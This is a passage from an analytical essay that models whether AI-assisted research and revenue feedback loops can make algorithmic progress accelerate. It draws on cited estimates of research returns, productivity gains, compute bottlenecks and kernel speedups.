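1. A small saving puts efficiency δ percent above its old path.
2. The absolute rate of improvement rises by F × δ percent.
3. The growth rate is the absolute rate divided by efficiency, which is itself δ percent higher. The growth rate therefore changes by (F − 1) × δ percent of g.
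4. The lead changes at the rate (F − 1)g, so after t years it is δ × e^((F−1)gt).

With efficiency growing 3x a year, g is ln 3, or about 1.10, and each year multiplies the lead by 3^(F−1).

| F | Lead from a 1% saving after 1 year | After 3 years |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.33% | 0.04% |
| 0.5 | 0.58% | 0.19% |
| 1 | 1% | 1% |
| 1.2 | 1.25% | 1.93% |

At F = 0.5, the lead halves about every 1.3 years (ln 2/(0.5 × 1.10)), because the developer without the saving still has easier ideas left to find and gradually catches up. A 1% saving, worth 1.4 days without feedback, would be worth 0.7 days after that time. A saving that starts at $5 million a year on a flat budget would total about $7.4 million over three years instead of $15 million. A 2x lead fades slightly more slowly, to about 1.46x in the first 1.3 years.

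A lead that never changes, as in the earlier valuation, corresponds to F = 1. Progress can continue when F is below 1 because developers keep adding researchers and compute. At F = 0.5, those additions must raise the rate of improvement by about 1.7x a year to keep efficiency growing 3x a year.

The derivation assumes that the saving draws on the same stock of ideas as later improvements, so finding it early leaves fewer easy ones. A faster kernel may not fit this assumption, since a better way to multiply matrices doesn't use up ideas about data or model design. If the saving is entirely separate, it persists while the stronger model still speeds up other research. With the invented elasticities above, a separate 1% saving would produce a lead that grows and levels off near 1.8%, even though F is only 0.5. That lead would last only as long as the kernel suited the developer's chips and models.

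Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, finds a similar threshold in a model that includes the delay before an improvement reaches the next system. Above the threshold, this delay limits how fast a lead can grow. If each development cycle takes six months and multiplies a lead by at most 1.5, the lead can grow by at most a factor of 2.25 a year, however much the developer spends on research. Burtsev also shows that several laboratories can cross the threshold together when none would alone. Suppose an improvement at either of two laboratories produces 60% as much further improvement there and 50% as much at the other. Successive improvements would shrink at either laboratory alone, but they would grow across the two because each produces 110% as much further improvement in total.

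### Is the research loop strong enough?

To compare the model with data, Cunningham and colleagues rearrange the condition F > 1 into three factors:

return to research × research effort's response to capability × capability's response to efficiency > 1.

The first factor includes the direct effect. It is estimated as the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort. Efficiency, laboratory staff and the supply of chips have each grown about 3x a year, which gives ln 3/ln 3 = 1.

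For the third factor, they use the Epoch Capabilities Index. Across Epoch AI's models, the score rises by about 4.5 points each time training compute doubles, or about 6.5 points per unit increase in the natural logarithm of compute. They assume that better algorithms raise the score just as additional compute does.

Nobody has measured the second factor directly, so the calculation gives a threshold for it. Acceleration sustains itself if each index point raises research productivity by more than 1/6.5, or about 15%. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Opus 4.7, so Anthropic would meet the condition if switching from Opus 4.7 to 4.8 raised its research productivity by more than about 15%.

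This threshold can be compared with an estimated productivity gain of 9% per point. Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025, when studies had not clearly shown that AI made engineers more productive. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher, and Anthropic's staff now report that Claude makes them about four times as productive. If the 16 points caused the whole increase, each one multiplied productivity by 4^(1/16), or 1.09.

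The table shows how much the comparison depends on its inputs. Each row after the first changes one assumption and is calculated from figures in the paper and elsewhere.

| Assumption | Threshold per index point | Estimate per index point |
|---|---|---|
| Cunningham and colleagues' values | 15% | 9% |
| A doubling of compute adds 3 points instead of 4.5 | 23% | 9% |
| Algorithms improve 10x a year instead of 3x | 7% | 9% |
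| Staff are twice as productive instead of four times | 15% | 4% |
| The whole fourfold gain came from the last 8 points | 15% | 19% |

Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely too high. The staff assessed their own productivity, and a METR survey of technical workers in early 2026 found self-reported gains of only 1.4x to 2x. The staff survey was also about a different model, Claude Mythos Preview. Even if the fourfold figure is accurate, human labor is only one input to research. If labor accounts for a third of research effort, quadrupling its productivity multiplies total effort by about 1.6, or 3% per point.

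An average can also hide a recent rise. Early coding assistants probably contributed little, and OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used to run coding models internally had grown 100-fold in six months. The same total gain would be above the threshold if it had all come recently, as the last row shows. But the rapid growth in compute used this way also means that research effort may now be growing faster than 3x a year, which would lower the return to research unless algorithms also improve faster.

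In a METR note, Whitfill and Cunningham, two of the paper's nine authors, call the calibration "very loose" and a first draft. The calibration is moderate evidence that the loop was too weak on average to sustain acceleration since early 2025, but weak evidence about the loop's strength now. At 9%, the three factors multiply to about 0.56. If the direct effect is zero, F is also 0.56, and the lead from a one-time saving halves in about 1.4 years.

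### Why faster kernels may produce only a spurt

AI is likely to speed up some parts of training much more than others. It can test a kernel in minutes by checking its output and timing it, but judging a new model design may require a large training run. If AI improves only the parts that are easy to test, progress can accelerate briefly and then slow down.

AI's ability to speed up training is limited partly because some parts of a run have little room to improve. A kernel that already runs at half its maximum efficiency, for example, can at most double in speed. Even without such a ceiling, Amdahl's law means that the steps AI hasn't improved come to dominate the run. If kernels take half of a run and AI keeps doubling their speed while everything else stays the same, the run will still take more than half its original time.

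| Doubling of kernel speed | Kernels' share of the run beforehand | Speedup of the whole run |
|---|---|---|
| First | 50% | 1.33x |
| Second | 33% | 1.20x |
| Third | 20% | 1.11x |
| Fourth | 11% | 1.06x |

Each doubling of kernel speed contributes less to the next AI model than the one before, though the engineering is equally impressive. In Cunningham and colleagues' model, the kernels' share of the run is the elasticity linking kernel speed to total efficiency. As that share falls, the feedback loop weakens in proportion. A loop that might have sustained acceleration with a share above 50% can't do so at 11%.

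There is some evidence that AI agents exhaust the easy gains quickly. When METR tested agents on the NanoGPT speedrun, the agents found cheap improvements at first, but their progress roughly leveled off after a few thousand dollars of spending per run. The returns to human labor diminished much more slowly. This result comes from one small optimization problem and one plotted agent run, and a newer model might level off much later.

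Acceleration could also be limited to particular abilities. An AI that becomes excellent at optimizing code can make training cheaper without getting better at medicine, management or other work that customers pay for. The developer's algorithms would then improve faster, but its revenue would grow no faster than before.

### Research on a fixed stock of chips

Eth and Davidson (2025) argue in *Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* that AI research could accelerate without any additional chips once AI can do all of it. Their example starts with one AI researcher that writes one paper a month. After two months and two papers, the AI is efficient enough for the same chips to run two researchers. If the next doubling takes six papers, the two researchers need three months, and later doublings take longer still. If it takes only three papers, they need a month and a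 half, and progress speeds up.

The difference depends on r, the number of times software efficiency doubles when cumulative research effort doubles. An r above 1 gives acceleration. Eth and Davidson collect these central estimates:

| Field | r |
|---|---|
| Computer chess | 0.8 |
| Linear programming | 1.1 |
| Image recognition | 1.4 |
| Reinforcement learning, efficiency in using data | 1.6 |
| Solvers for logic problems | 3.5 |
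| Algorithms in general | About 4 |

They consider image recognition the most relevant, with a 90% range of 0.8 to 2.4. The last figure is much rougher, because it comes from dividing 28% yearly improvement in algorithms by 7% yearly growth in programming jobs and computer science degrees. They then raise their estimate to account for better post-training and new capabilities, and settle on a best guess of about 1 to 4.

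Eth and Davidson's r plays the same role as the return to research in Cunningham and colleagues' calibration, where that return equals 1. Eth and Davidson assume that AI has replaced human researchers, so doubling software efficiency also doubles research effort. In Cunningham and colleagues' calibration for current models, research effort responds only about 0.56 times as strongly, so r would have to exceed about 1.8 for acceleration to sustain itself. Much of the apparent disagreement is therefore about when AI can take over research rather than how quickly ideas get harder to find.

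Tadepalli questions whether doubling efficiency doubles research effort, since a thousand mediocre researchers may not be able to replace one excellent one. In his model, AI must be able to do a growing share of research tasks, or the tasks left to people will limit progress. It must also need less compute to run, or the fixed stock of chips will be spread too thinly over the tasks it can do. The return on each of these improvements must exceed 1.

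Tadepalli's central estimates are 3.45 for the range of tasks and 1.07 for efficiency. Both conditions hold in 49% of his simulations, but he warns that this is not the probability that acceleration will happen. Learning the true rate of efficiency progress would remove 45% of the uncertainty about the result. Acceleration occurs in none of the fifth of simulations with the slowest efficiency progress and in 85% of the fifth with the fastest.

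In this model, efficiency means how much compute it takes to run AI researchers, not to train them. A faster training kernel doesn't by itself let the same chips run more researchers. To speed up research, the developer would have to use the saving to train either a smaller model of equal quality or a stronger model that can do more of the research.

All these calculations treat thinking as the scarce input, but researchers also need compute to test their ideas. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, estimate how easily labor can replace experimental compute. Their data cover 27 company-years at OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Compute became much cheaper relative to wages over that period, and the companies used much more of it per employee. From these changes they estimate an elasticity of substitution of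 2.58, which means the two inputs replace each other easily.

The answer reverses if useful experiments have to be close to the size of the largest models. Those experiments became more expensive relative to wages as the models grew. The estimated elasticity is then −0.10, which is impossible in the model but statistically indistinguishable from zero. At zero, adding researchers achieves nothing without more experiments. With a fixed stock of chips, research effort could grow only up to a limit, and progress could accelerate only if existing algorithms alone made later ones easy enough to find. Whitfill and Wu consider that implausible, because it would allow an explosion even with a constant number of human researchers.

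Their data can't show which estimate is right. They lacked figures for experimental compute, so they assumed it was always one-third of training compute. This assumption holds the number of frontier-sized experiments constant, and they acknowledge that the second estimate "could be badly wrong" if the ratio has changed.

Eth and Davidson respond to the compute objection by arguing that better algorithms also make experiments cheaper. This is true for experiments of a fixed size. But if a developer uses the same improvement to train a larger model, its frontier-sized experiments need more effective compute too. Suppose a developer spends $500 million on a final run and $4.5 billion on experiments that each cost as much as the final run. A method that doubles the efficiency of both the final run and the experiments could affect its next $5 billion budget in two ways.

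| Use of the saving | Final run, in effective compute | Number of frontier-sized experiments |
|---|---|---|
| Enlarge the final run and every experiment | 2x | 9 |
| Keep both at the planned size | 1x | 19 |

Real developers would choose something between these extremes and run many smaller experiments. But the example shows that using a saving to train a stronger model now can leave less compute for research into the next one.

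A better reply is that small experiments can predict the results of large ones. OpenAI predicted some properties of GPT-4 from models trained with less than a thousandth of its compute. Whitfill and Wu point out that if the ability to extrapolate stayed fixed, the required experiments would still grow with the models, and the bottleneck would remain. AI researchers would have to keep getting better at extrapolating. The combined saving shrank in Sanderson and colleagues' larger model, which suggests that this won't be easy, but skilled AI researchers might learn to predict such changes. The most important disagreement between the two sides is over whether they can.

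Training compute could also be a bottleneck. Cunningham and colleagues describe an extreme case in which better algorithms help only if training runs also grow, so capability stalls when compute is fixed. The large gains from transformers at scale make a weaker version plausible. Cunningham and colleagues also offer the counterargument that developers may have found methods suited to large runs because their runs were growing. If compute stopped growing, researchers would have more reason to look for methods that work in small runs.

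### The revenue loop

A stronger model can pay for more compute even if it never helps with research. In the simplest version of this loop, capability raises revenue, revenue buys training compute, and the compute raises capability. Cunningham and colleagues assume that spending on compute rises in proportion to revenue. The loop can then sustain acceleration without better algorithms if

revenue's response to capability × capability's response to training compute > 1.

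The second factor is again about 6.5, so each index point would have to raise revenue by about 15%. At 14 points a year, capability gains would have to increase revenue more than eightfold each year. AI companies' revenue has grown about 3x a year, although Anthropic's has grown faster. Even if better models caused all of that growth, each point raised revenue by only about 8%, which gives the loop a strength of about 0.51.

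However, the research and revenue loops reinforce each other, because revenue also buys compute for experiments and for running AI researchers, which leads to better algorithms. Under the full condition, acceleration sustains itself if three terms sum to more than 1. The table combines the estimates above with a rough assumption that compute accounts for two-thirds of research costs. It leaves out any effect of revenue on training data.

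| Loop | Generous estimates | If both responses to capability are half as strong |
|---|---|---|
| Better models speed up research | 0.56 | 0.28 |
| Revenue buys training compute | 0.51 | 0.26 |
| Revenue buys research compute | 0.34 | 0.17 |
| Total | 1.41 | 0.71 |

The generous column is above 1 although each loop alone is well below 1. That column uses the fourfold productivity claim and credits capability with all revenue growth, some of which would have happened anyway as more businesses adopted existing models, so it isn't evidence that acceleration is under way. Still, the calculation shows that testing only the research loop could give false reassurance.

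*When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) reaches a similar conclusion for the whole economy. In its model, growth becomes explosive if the technological and economic loops together overcome diminishing returns to research. In one simulation, fully automating software research and 5% of the work in other sectors makes growth infinite within six years. Current AI models haven't reached the degree of automation this scenario assumes.

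There is little direct evidence on the revenue loop. In a survey of more than 5,000 executives that Cunningham and colleagues cite, nine in ten reported that AI had not affected their company's productivity or employment over the previous three years. On average, they expected it to raise productivity by 1.4% over the next three years. AI companies also collect only a small part of the value their models create, since many people would have to be paid much more than a chatbot's price to give it up.

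For now, investors finance much of the companies' spending, so a better model can increase the compute budget by raising investors' expectations before it earns any revenue. The loop could therefore run faster than one would predict from sales figures. It could also break suddenly if investors lost confidence, even while the models kept improving.

If each index point raises revenue by 8% and each doubling of effective compute adds 3 points, a 1% saving would raise a developer's budget by about 0.3%. For a $500 million run, that is an extra $1.7 million, compared with the $5 million that the saving is worth directly. A method that doubled efficiency would add about $130 million. Both increases are upper estimates, and unless investors advance the money, the developer can't spend it until customers have paid for the stronger model.
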